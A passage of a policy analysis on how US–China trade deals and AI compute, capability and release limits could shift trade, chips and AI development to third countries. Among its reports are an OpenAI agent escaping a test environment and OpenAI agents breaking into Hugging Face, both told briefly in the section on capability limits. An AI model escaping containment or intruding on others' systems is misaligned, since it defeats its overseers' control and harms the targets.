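*Managed Trade* (Cerutti, Chen and colleagues, 2019), an International Monetary Fund paper from before the deal, considered a more extreme case in which China closed its whole $337 billion trade surplus with the United States by buying American goods. The European Union would lose $61 billion of exports, Japan $54 billion and South Korea $46 billion. South Korea's loss would be more than 3 per cent of its national income.

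Even if their assumptions are right, these forecasts probably overstate the harm, because they count only lost sales to China. American farmers cannot double their harvest in a year, so many of the extra soybeans for China would have come from shipments meant for Europe or the rest of Asia. Buyers there would have needed a new supplier, which could have been Brazil. Chowdhry and Felbermayr doubted that Brazil's other markets were big enough to make up for a large loss in China, but those markets would have grown if American soybeans had left them.

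Parts of the agreement could have helped outsiders. China promised stronger patent protection and an end to forced technology transfer. Chowdhry and Felbermayr thought China would probably have to put such promises into laws that treated all foreign companies alike.

China fell far short of its purchase commitment. The US Trade Representative's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) puts the two-year commitment at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion, which means China bought about $318 billion. Without the promised $200 billion increase, the commitment was about $335 billion, or two more years at the 2017 rate. China therefore bought less than it would have at that rate, and the deal as a whole cannot have displaced other sellers on anything like the predicted scale.

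The pandemic, which began within weeks of the signing, explains some of the shortfall. The agreement was also weakly designed, since it cut no tariffs itself and each country's only real remedy was to suspend the deal. In October 2025, nearly four years after the purchase period ended, American officials opened their investigation under Section 301, the same law the chip industry had invoked in 1985.

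The two governments have since tried again with soybeans. China pledged to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year through 2028. But in the first half of 2026 its imports from the United States fell by 42.4 per cent to 9.31 million tonnes, while its imports from Brazil rose by 9.1 per cent to 34.75 million tonnes (Patrick 2026, *Brazil widens lead over US in China's soybean market despite Trump-Xi deal*).

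China then bought heavily from the autumn harvest, ordering 8.2 million tonnes of the new American crop by 29 October (Good 2026, *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying*). By mid-November it was close to its soybean target but unlikely to meet a wider pledge on farm goods (Good 2026, *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful*). The Chinese government says any further buying will depend on tariff cuts that the two sides agreed in September. Brazil's losses therefore depend on whether China finds it useful to keep its promise in a given month.

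### Exporters that gained from the tariff war

In 2018 and 2019, before Phase One, the United States and China put tariffs on about $450 billion of trade. A tariff war is not an agreement, but like the car restraint, it left buyers looking for another supplier. *The US-China Trade War and Global Reallocations* (Fajgelbaum, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) uses exports of some 5,200 products from 48 other countries to compare products that the tariffs hit with products that they did not.

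For every 10 per cent that the United States added to its tariff on a Chinese product, other countries' exports of that product to the United States grew by about 3 per cent. Their exports to China did not change on average, even though China had cut its tariffs on many of their goods.

More surprisingly, their exports of the same products to the rest of the world also grew. If factories had been at full capacity, selling more to America would have meant selling less elsewhere. Fajgelbaum and colleagues think that in some countries costs fell as output rose, so American orders made exporters more competitive everywhere. This resembles the learning effect in chip-making, although they cannot tell from their data whether costs fell because of new plants, better ports or something else.

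On average, a country's exports of the taxed products grew 6.5 per cent more than its exports of other products. Thailand's relative gain was 14.1 per cent and Mexico's 12 per cent, while Canada's was only 2.6 per cent. Ukraine's exports fell by 11.7 per cent, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. South Korea and Vietnam were also among the countries that gained most, and both were on the list of countries that stood to lose from Phase One.

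The goods a country sold before the war explained little of this variation. About 80 per cent of it came from factors specific to each country. NBER's summary, *How the US-China Trade War Affected the Rest of the World*, reports that gains were larger on average where strong trade agreements covered more of a country's exports and where foreign companies had invested more. The figures stop at the end of 2019, so they do not show how long the gains lasted.

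### What decides whether an outsider gains

Outsiders gained when the two powers made, sold or built less, or traded less with each other, because this left a need that outsiders could meet or a weapon that only outsiders could build. A promise to buy from a particular seller redirects trade and creates no such opening. The 1986 agreement restricted Japanese sales through price floors and redirected Japanese purchases through a 20 per cent target, though that target counted foreign chips from any country. Phase One's purchase targets counted only American goods. A US–China cap on AI training would restrict an activity. A Chinese promise to buy American AI chips in return for looser export controls would redirect sales, leaving any other country that hoped to sell AI chips to China worse off.

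How much an outsider gains depends partly on whether it can expand. Carmakers in Italy and West Germany could fill the gap in France straight away, while Samsung could do so in 1987 only because it had kept building during the slump. An outsider that cannot expand may still profit from higher prices, as European carmakers did in America. It also matters how similar the outsider's products are to the leaders'. Fajgelbaum and colleagues found that Ukraine and Colombia exported less when the tariffs cut trade between the two powers, because buyers used their goods together with Chinese and American ones.

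**Access to inputs.** China could build its missiles at home, so neither Washington nor Moscow could stop it by withholding parts. Brazil can grow soybeans without permission from the United States or China. South Korean chipmakers were much more exposed because they needed American designs and Japanese machines to take Japan's customers. In the 1980s, they could buy both.

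## How limits on chips and training could move compute to third countries

The chips that train leading AI models come mostly from American designers and Taiwanese factories, so a third country can gain from a US–China compute deal only if it can still buy or rent them. Such a deal might set a quota for chip sales to China, a cap on the computation used to train one model, or a ceiling on each country's total stock of chips. The United States has restricted chip sales to Huawei since 2019 and to China generally since 2022, and in 2025 it drew up ceilings for most other countries. These restrictions provide some evidence of where chips go when a rule keeps them from a buyer.

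### A quota on chip sales to China

The United States already has a unilateral quota of this kind. A Commerce Department rule of 15 January (Federal Register 2026) covers sales to China of the Nvidia H200 and of chips with similar or lower performance. The department used to presume that it would refuse such sales, but now reviews each application individually. The exporter must certify that its shipments of the chip to China will total no more than half of its shipments to customers in the United States. It must also certify that the sales will not delay any American customer's order, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. In an agreement, the United States and China could keep this structure and negotiate the percentage.

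Such a quota can leave other buyers with more chips than a free market would, but fewer than a ban would. Suppose a company can make 1.8 million units of a chip in a year and American customers buy 1 million. If China may buy none, 800,000 are left for other countries. If China buys its full quota of 500,000, 300,000 are left. If Chinese companies would buy 700,000 in a free market, only 100,000 would be left.

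The American controls are close to a ban, and looser controls were reportedly among Xi's main requests in September. A quota negotiated now would therefore probably increase China's purchases, leaving fewer chips for third countries while supply was short. The January rule does not protect them, because an exporter could meet all the rule's conditions even if sales to China delayed deliveries to a data centre in France.

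The conditions on delay and factory capacity make sense only because chips are scarce. When a maker has more orders than it can fill, a new rule may change the waiting time more than the price. Suppose a maker produces 100,000 chips a month and has orders for 600,000, including 180,000 from China, so a new customer waits six months. If a strict quota cancels 120,000 of the Chinese orders, the wait falls to 4.8 months, and a Korean buyer at the back of the queue gets its chips about five weeks sooner even though the maker's output has not changed.

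This is a serious objection to the idea that a sales quota would create an opening like the one Samsung found in 1987. Samsung added chips to the world's supply, whereas the Korean buyer in this example only gets existing chips earlier. It may not even get them earlier, because the maker may choose to serve American cloud companies with much larger orders first. Still, a third country cares about its own share as well as the world total, and a few thousand chips that arrive early could matter a good deal to a small AI industry.

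Over several years, the quota would also reduce the total number of chips made. A chip maker that expected fewer Chinese orders would reserve less factory capacity, and its suppliers would build less. Some of the chips that the quota seemed to free for other countries would then not be made.

### Huawei's other suppliers

A quota also leads Chinese buyers to look for other sellers. Huawei turned to Taiwan and South Korea after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in May 2019. Americans may not supply foreign companies on that list without a licence. American companies supplied only 5 per cent of China's chip imports, according to Bown, so they had little power to cause a shortage. The American chip industry's association examined more than 50 kinds of chip that a 5G network needs and found only three that might be hard to get outside the United States.

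The Taiwanese and Korean suppliers had about a year to benefit before the US Commerce Department extended its foreign direct product rule in May 2020. The rule lets the department control goods that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC and Samsung had to choose between selling to Huawei and keeping the American machines and software that they needed for all their customers. Three American companies sold about 85 per cent of the world's chip-design software, so the suppliers had a strong reason to give up Huawei. By November Huawei was selling off part of its smartphone business.

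By the summer of 2020, the American toolmakers' trade association estimated that the May rule had also cost its members $17 million in sales to companies with no connection to Huawei. It warned that foreign customers would start to design their factories without American equipment.

Companies in third countries would find it harder to replace American AI chips than the chips Huawei needed in 2019, because fewer companies make a good substitute. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS when the 2025 ceilings were new, put Huawei's AI chips one to two generations behind Nvidia's and predicted that China would need most of them at home. A company in Korea or Europe could design a rival chip and have TSMC make it, but the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips now applies worldwide, so Washington could stop that company from selling to China. Outside companies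 could replace American sellers only if Washington let them, perhaps as part of a deal.

### Renting chips abroad

For most Chinese companies, renting chips abroad was easier than finding a new supplier. An engineer in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and until November 2026 American law mostly allowed it. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network did not count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy the chips.

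Local operators in Johor, in southern Malaysia, installed chips that could not legally be sent to China, and rented them to Chinese customers. Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips at a Johor data centre for the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to a New York Times report mentioned in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). CSIS expected ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of Malaysian capacity by 2027.

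American controls moved compute to Malaysia, much as a US–China quota might move it to a third country. Malaysia gained construction work, rent and a large share of the region's data centres. It gained much less technical capability, because the customers kept the models, and most of the people who knew how to train them worked in China.

Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips outright through subsidiaries abroad. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the necessary licences. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), issued guidance that suppliers still needed a licence to provide such chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. A spokesperson said this had been the rule since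 2023.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of the rental route. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster sets out the terms in its client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

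A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the size in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. If each had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and averaged 40 per cent of it, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

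Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites. It also needs a licence to switch chips bought for a local customer to a Chinese one. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The exemption could cover part of what a company like ByteDance rents, and inspectors may find it hard to tell whether the same chips are also training a language model.

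The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company. Exporters must file monthly reports on sales under that exemption. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and further licence requirements. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so some of these terms may change.

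The first reports of its effects came within a week. People familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot told reporters that it expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power. A rival, Z.AI, had hoped to finish training and release its next flagship model by the end of the year, but one person thought the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI was already behind schedule, however, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Both forecasts also came from unnamed sources before the 90 days had run out.

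The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese ones. The rent for one Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Lost Chinese demand may have caused the fall, but a few weeks of prices are too little to establish that. If it did, a rule can lower prices for other users even when new chips are scarce, because the chips already in Johor cannot easily be moved.

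At those prices, an operator with 10,000 B300s would earn about $46 million less in a year, but one month without a customer would cost it about $56 million. A Malaysian start-up that rented 1,000 of the chips for 90 days would save $1.1 million on a bill of $16.7 million. Lower prices therefore hurt a third country's operators and help the companies that rent chips from them, and Malaysia has far more operators than developers of large models.

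Because American companies are exempt, they will probably take over much of the space. The data centre and its chips would then stay in Johor, with an American company replacing a Chinese one as the customer. A Malaysian company would need a licence to buy the same chips for itself.

### A cap on the size of a training run

A sales quota forces a chipmaker to find other buyers, whereas a cap on use leaves owners with chips that they will try to use for something else.

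Suppose the United States and China forbid their companies to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train one model, and an American company had planned a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips. At the speed assumed above, the planned run would have taken 145 days, while the largest run under the cap would take 29. The company can use the chips for the other 116 days to answer customers' queries, test new ideas or train several smaller models. It has little reason to sell its chips or cancel its next order, so chip prices and waiting times would barely change at first.

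Plans for new data centres might change more. A company builds one very large cluster, instead of several smaller ones near its customers, partly to train one very large model. Under a cap, it could split the project up, or it could move the cluster abroad if the cap did not apply there. How much compute moved would depend on whether the cap applied to the location, the company or the chip.

| What the cap covers | American company using chips in Malaysia | French company using chips in France | French company renting chips in the United States |
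|---|---|---|---|
| Training in the United States or China | No limit | No limit | Capped |
| Training by American or Chinese companies anywhere | Capped | No limit | No limit |
| Training on any chip that American export rules cover | Capped | Capped | Capped |

If the cap depended on where a model was trained, American companies would have a strong reason to train their largest models in Malaysia or the Gulf. Those countries would gain data centres and rent, as Malaysia did from Chinese customers. Some engineers might move there too, but the companies would still own the models.

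A cap that applied to the company would give more to foreign developers. The American owner of the 100,000 chips could rent them out for the 116 days it no longer needed them for training. That would give a French customer 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times what the owner could use for its own model. The French company would not have to buy chips or wait for them, but it would need enough money and people who knew how to manage a run of that size. With 20,000 chips of its own, it would need about two years to perform the full 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

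American officials could anticipate this shift, because they have already written rules against it. The export framework of January 2025 let companies in 18 partner countries buy advanced chips without a licence if they promised, among other things, not to rent companies from outside those countries enough computing power to train a frontier model. That rule limited what outsiders could train but did not restrict American developers, whereas a US–China cap would restrict American developers but not those in third countries.

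No government has capped the size of its own companies' training runs, so there is no record of how companies would respond. They would probably try to split one run into several, each below the limit, much as Japanese exporters split chip orders to avoid MITI's licence checks.

### A ceiling on the total number of chips

A ceiling on each country's stock of chips would have much larger effects on the market, because companies at the limit could buy only replacements. Suppose the world's makers can produce 10 million AI chips a year and American and Chinese companies would otherwise buy 8 million. If a treaty froze both countries' stocks, their companies would buy only the 2 million they need to replace old chips, and demand would fall by 6 million chips a year. The queue for chips would soon disappear and makers would have to cut prices.

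Buyers elsewhere, who had been taking 2 million chips a year, could now buy as many as their money, electricity and buildings allowed. CSIS put the cost of 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, doubling their purchases to 4 million chips would cost an extra $50 billion a year, not counting the buildings to house them. If they did so, they would take up 2 million of the 6 million chips, and leakage would be 33 per cent. Makers would cut their output to 6 million.

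If a ceiling on chips counted them by location, the developer of a planned campus in Texas could cancel the site and take its order to a country with cheap power. If the ceiling counted chips by owner, the developer could not get around it by owning chips abroad, but a local company could buy them and rent them to the developer. Only a ceiling that also counted rented chips would stop this. The US government took four years, from October 2022 to November 2026, to extend its broad controls on China from bought chips to rented ones.

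Scarcity matters less here than under a sales quota. During a shortage, waiting customers can make up for the loss of a modest number of Chinese orders, but they could not make up for a freeze on most of the world's demand. According to industry figures that CSIS used, more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was in the United States alone.

Such a ceiling could hurt third countries that supply the industry. In the example, makers produce 40 per cent fewer chips and so need 40 per cent less of South Korea's high-bandwidth memory, unless prices fall far enough to bring in more buyers. Taiwan's chip factories would face the same problem. South Korea gained from the 1986 agreement but could lose from a ceiling, at least until its own companies had bought enough chips to make up for the lost exports.

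### The 2025 ceilings on other countries

The closest thing to a chip ceiling was a US rule that applied to third countries, issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. It aimed to stop China and other rivals from obtaining chips or advanced models through third countries and to keep the United States in the lead. The bureau also wanted trusted foreign companies to have enough chips to benefit from AI.

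The US AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups. Companies from 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Britain, could buy almost freely. China and other countries under an arms embargo could buy almost nothing. Every other country had a quota that CSIS converts to about 50,000 H100 chips in total up to the end of 2027. Companies that met strict security conditions could apply for more, up to about 320,000 by then. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the quota.

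The bureau meant the quotas to let these countries develop any model below the frontier, which the rule set at 10²⁶ FLOP. But 50,000 H100s, running at the speed used above, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. The quota would have kept a country below the frontier only because its government was unlikely to put every chip into one cluster, or because the frontier would have moved by the time the country had bought them all.

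The rule also required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in the United States and its partners, with no more than 7 per cent in any one quota country. CSIS thought Malaysia would lose most. A Malaysian operator might have borrowed billions to build a data centre for Nvidia's newest chips and then been unable to buy enough of them. It could have leased the space to an American cloud company, but that company might have reached its 7 per cent limit. CSIS expected the American software company Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, to reach that limit.

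The customers would then have gone to a country without a quota. CSIS thought Australia was most likely to benefit, because it had plenty of energy and experienced data-centre operators who already built for the big cloud companies. This forecast supports the view that a ceiling moves data centres to countries it doesn't cover, but it comes from one analyst's reading of planned projects.

Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but that month, after protests from the industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. CSIS had thought the new administration was more likely to keep and extend it. The remote-access rule formally removed most of the framework in November 2026, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

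Washington could therefore revive the quotas. If it combined them with a US–China ceiling, no large buyer would be free to take the chips that American and Chinese companies gave up, and chipmakers would produce fewer. CSIS warned that some countries under quotas would not accept them for long. It expected the richer ones to develop their own AI chips together, slower than Nvidia's but good enough for many industrial uses, or to build on the open-weight models that Chinese developers give away.

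## How limits on capability and release could favour developers elsewhere

The United States and China could also agree to limit how capable AI models may be or how developers may release them, without restricting chips. A company in a third country would then be free to exceed those limits, if it could do so without the leaders' help.

### What a capability limit has to define

American AI companies have begun to argue over how to write such a limit. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it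 passed each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. In September one of its AI agents got out of a test environment, and the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. If American and Chinese companies alone agreed to such pauses, competitors elsewhere might benefit.

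Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, writing code and being helpful. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that depend partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p over a long text, where p is the probability the model gives each correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7.

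Loss per token depends on how a company splits words into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 1.4 per word. If one splits the average word into 2 tokens and the other into 1.4, their losses per token are 0.7 and 1.0. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a simple comparison would put its models closer to any limit. Scoring models per character on a shared test text would remove most of this problem.

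Other problems are harder to fix. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it, the first being that it ignores progress from reinforcement learning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

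Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never wrote the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss subtler tricks unless they could inspect the company's training methods and data.

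The third drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. He suggests also tracking how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

This dispute affects how much third countries could gain. If a US–China treaty limited only pretraining loss, American and Chinese companies could go on improving their models in other ways, and their customers would have little reason to switch to developers elsewhere. Larsen and his co-authors think it plausible that further training of existing models could produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. A limit on the finished model would give developers in third countries more room to compete.

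### Researchers and companies that move

An American or Chinese company might respond to a limit by moving its research to a country without one. Whether that would help depends on whether the limit applies to companies or to places. OpenAI's proposal is for companies to adopt, so an American developer would still be bound by its limit in London or Singapore. If a treaty instead limited the models that anyone developed on American or Chinese soil, a company could avoid the limit by moving. This would be easier for companies that already have a base abroad. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's most capable models, has its headquarters in London.

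If the limit applied to companies, researchers could still resign and join a developer in a third country. There is no direct evidence of how many would, because no government has yet told AI developers to stop at a given level of capability. The nearest recent case is Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. In 2025 it moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore, where it had easier access to American investors and technology. At the end of the year the American company Meta agreed to buy it, and Chinese regulators began to review the deal, so Singapore might not have kept the company for long. A small team can move quickly when rules at home get in its way, but Manus built its product on other companies' models, so it could leave without a large computing cluster of its own.

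Leaving the United States or China would be much harder for a team that wanted to train a frontier model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, leaving about 18 per cent for the rest of the world. Most researchers who left would therefore have far fewer chips to work with, unless their new employer could rent more from the countries they had left.

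Some of the people best able to build a competing model also want limits. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. They seem unlikely to move abroad to develop AI faster, but a few dozen colleagues who disagreed could be enough to start a company there.

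### Followers that close the gap

The second route does not require anyone to move. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The gap on the group's index of general capability was 8 points, which implies that the frontier advances by about 2 points a month. The gap had widened slightly since the previous measurement in October 2025 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model is 6 to 7 months behind (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

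These figures show that followers can stay close to the leaders, but most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. In July one of them, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that, on 35 tests whose results Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, though companies tend to publish tests that suit their models. A US–China agreement would bind Moonshot too. The four-month gap is therefore a poor guide to what a French or Korean developer could do, and a third country whose open models trail China's is more than four months behind the leaders.

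Suppose a developer in a third country improves by 2 points a month and is 24 points, or 12 months, behind the leaders. If the leaders stop, it catches up in a year. If they slow to 1 point a month, it needs two years. Most proposals are closer to the second case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, only that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. OpenAI's limits would also rise over time, which shortens the period in which an outsider could overtake the leaders.

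*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) considers a stricter rule under which, from January 2027, each American AI company would use no more than 15 per cent of its computing power to make its models more capable. It estimates that this could delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. That would be just long enough for the developer in the example, and only if it lost nothing when the leaders slowed down.

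American officials already worry about other countries catching up, but mostly about China. In September 2026, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. An agreement with China would answer that objection. Someone would then make the same argument about the next most advanced country, but it would be weaker because that country would be further behind.

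Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the American lead in research is only a few months and hard to rely on, because China or other states could erase much of it by stealing or distilling American models. In Parrack's view, the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power. That advantage would be larger over any third country, and it would not shrink while the leaders waited.

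### Customers who want more than the leaders may sell

The price floors of 1986 let Korean companies undercut Japanese ones. A limit on the capability of new models would work differently, because the leading developers could keep selling their existing models at any price. A developer in a third country would win few customers until its model was better than the ones the leaders could still sell.

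Some limits could even make the leaders' models cheaper. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for research on capabilities and 19 per cent to serve customers. After the limit, research gets 19 per cent and serving customers gets 51 per cent. The company could then handle more than two and a half times as many requests with the same equipment, and it would probably have to cut prices to attract that many. A smaller competitor abroad would lose sales, although companies there that use AI would save money.

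Limits on what a model will do for its users give developers elsewhere a more immediate opportunity. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's French chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that when the company tried to defend itself with closed American models, their safeguards blocked it. It used an open Chinese model instead, as Roytburg reported. Because of their own safeguards, the American companies lost this work to a model that was free to download.

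Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's business grow so fast. Both models are Chinese, so a US–China agreement that restricted release would cut their users off from later versions. A developer in a third country could then compete for those users, and would not have to match the best American models to win them.

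The evidence does not show how large this business would be. The Hugging Face case involves one company in an emergency, and good test results for Chinese models do not show how many customers switched to them because of a restriction. Buyers also choose suppliers for price, reliability and trust.

### Armed forces outside a two-power pledge

If the United States and China kept the unwritten understanding that Bessent described, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, armed forces elsewhere would still be free to leave more of those decisions to machines. Since the 1990s, for example, Israel has sold the Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and attacks them without a person choosing each target.

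An army outside the agreement could act faster where waiting for a person slows a decision, as in shooting down a swarm of drones. Its country's arms makers could sell weapons that American and Chinese companies no longer made, but this would need a stricter pledge, because companies in both countries can now develop the software and add a step for human approval. Some of these gains might come without any agreement, just as China would probably have built many of its missiles even without the 1987 treaty, which did not restrict it.

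Military users might not need a frontier model. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's but deploying them faster in drones, robots and missile targeting. A middle-sized country could try the same, but it would have far less computing power than either leader, and Parrack expects computing power to decide how many AI systems a country can use at once.

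There is no evidence yet of an outsider gaining from the pledge, which is only weeks old. Some outsiders may want a similar rule for themselves. In September Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that the top priority was to "retain human judgment and control" over AI.

### What followers take from the leaders

These gains assume that developers elsewhere keep improving after the leaders stop, but much of their progress builds on the leaders' work. They read the leaders' published research, train their own models on the answers of better ones, and download and adapt open-weight models. Some also steal methods or models. If the leaders produce nothing new, all of these sources eventually run out.

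*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this point to argue that the United States could slow its own companies without China taking the lead, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and worse models and algorithms to steal. The same reasoning should apply more strongly to third countries, most of which have fewer researchers and chips than China. If China also held back its developers, third countries would lose two sources of help at once.

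The clearest recent sign of such dependence is that Z.AI fell behind schedule partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Anthropic thinks distillation matters enough that American policymakers should disrupt it. Epoch's figures are harder to interpret. The lag has stayed nearly constant, which would happen if followers copied the leaders, but also if they improved independently at the same speed.

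The leaders have already become more secretive. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A treaty that stopped the leaders from publishing their methods would therefore take less from outsiders than it would have a few years ago.

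The best open-weight models are still free, so a company that lacks the money to train a frontier model can download one and train it further on its own language or industry. This is still expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and just storing them at one byte each takes 2.8 terabytes of memory, or 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. But a university or a medium-sized company can rent 35 chips, whereas training such a model from scratch takes thousands.

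The two governments may have good reason to stop such releases. In a test by Epoch, GLM 5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download that model and remove its safeguards. If the United States and China agreed not to release stronger models, third countries could keep the ones they already had, but their companies would fall behind as those models aged. Given that risk, Pakistan's warning about the denial of technology and Delangue's view that the greater danger is control of AI by a few companies and countries both make sense.

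Two other effects would help followers. Larsen and his co-authors point out that companies under a limit would keep discovering better methods they could not use, and that someone might leak or steal them. A third country could use a stolen method at once, while the company that invented it had to wait. A rule can also force companies to publish more. Under one option that Lifland and his co-authors propose, companies would have to spend at least a quarter of their computing power on safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. The rule is meant to keep companies from using this research to advance capabilities in secret, but much of it might also be useful to other developers.

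OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to get closer to "today's frontier" and become widely available. Catching up like this is easier than overtaking, because a follower can learn from the leaders' existing models until it has nearly matched them. After that, it has to find the next improvement itself.

### Limits on development and limits on release

An outsider's prospects also depend on whether the leaders stop building better models or only stop releasing them. Suppose the leaders' best score on Epoch's index is 174, the record Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set in November, and rises by 2 points a month. The outsider's best score is 150 (an invented figure) and rises by 2 points a month while the outsider has a better model to learn from, but by only 1 point a month without one. The table gives the scores after 18 months.

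| Agreement | Leaders' best model on sale | Leaders' best private model | Outsider's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 210 | 186 |
| Limit on development | 174 | 174 | 180 |
| Limit on development, outsider loses access to the leaders' models | 174 | 174 | 168 |
| Limit on release | 174 | 210 | 180 |

Under a limit on development, the outsider catches up with the leaders after a year and then pulls slightly ahead. Under a limit on release, it also ends up selling the best model on the market, so it could win customers. But its gap to the leaders' private models grows from 24 points at the start to 30. When the limit ends, the leaders can release those models at once and win the customers back.

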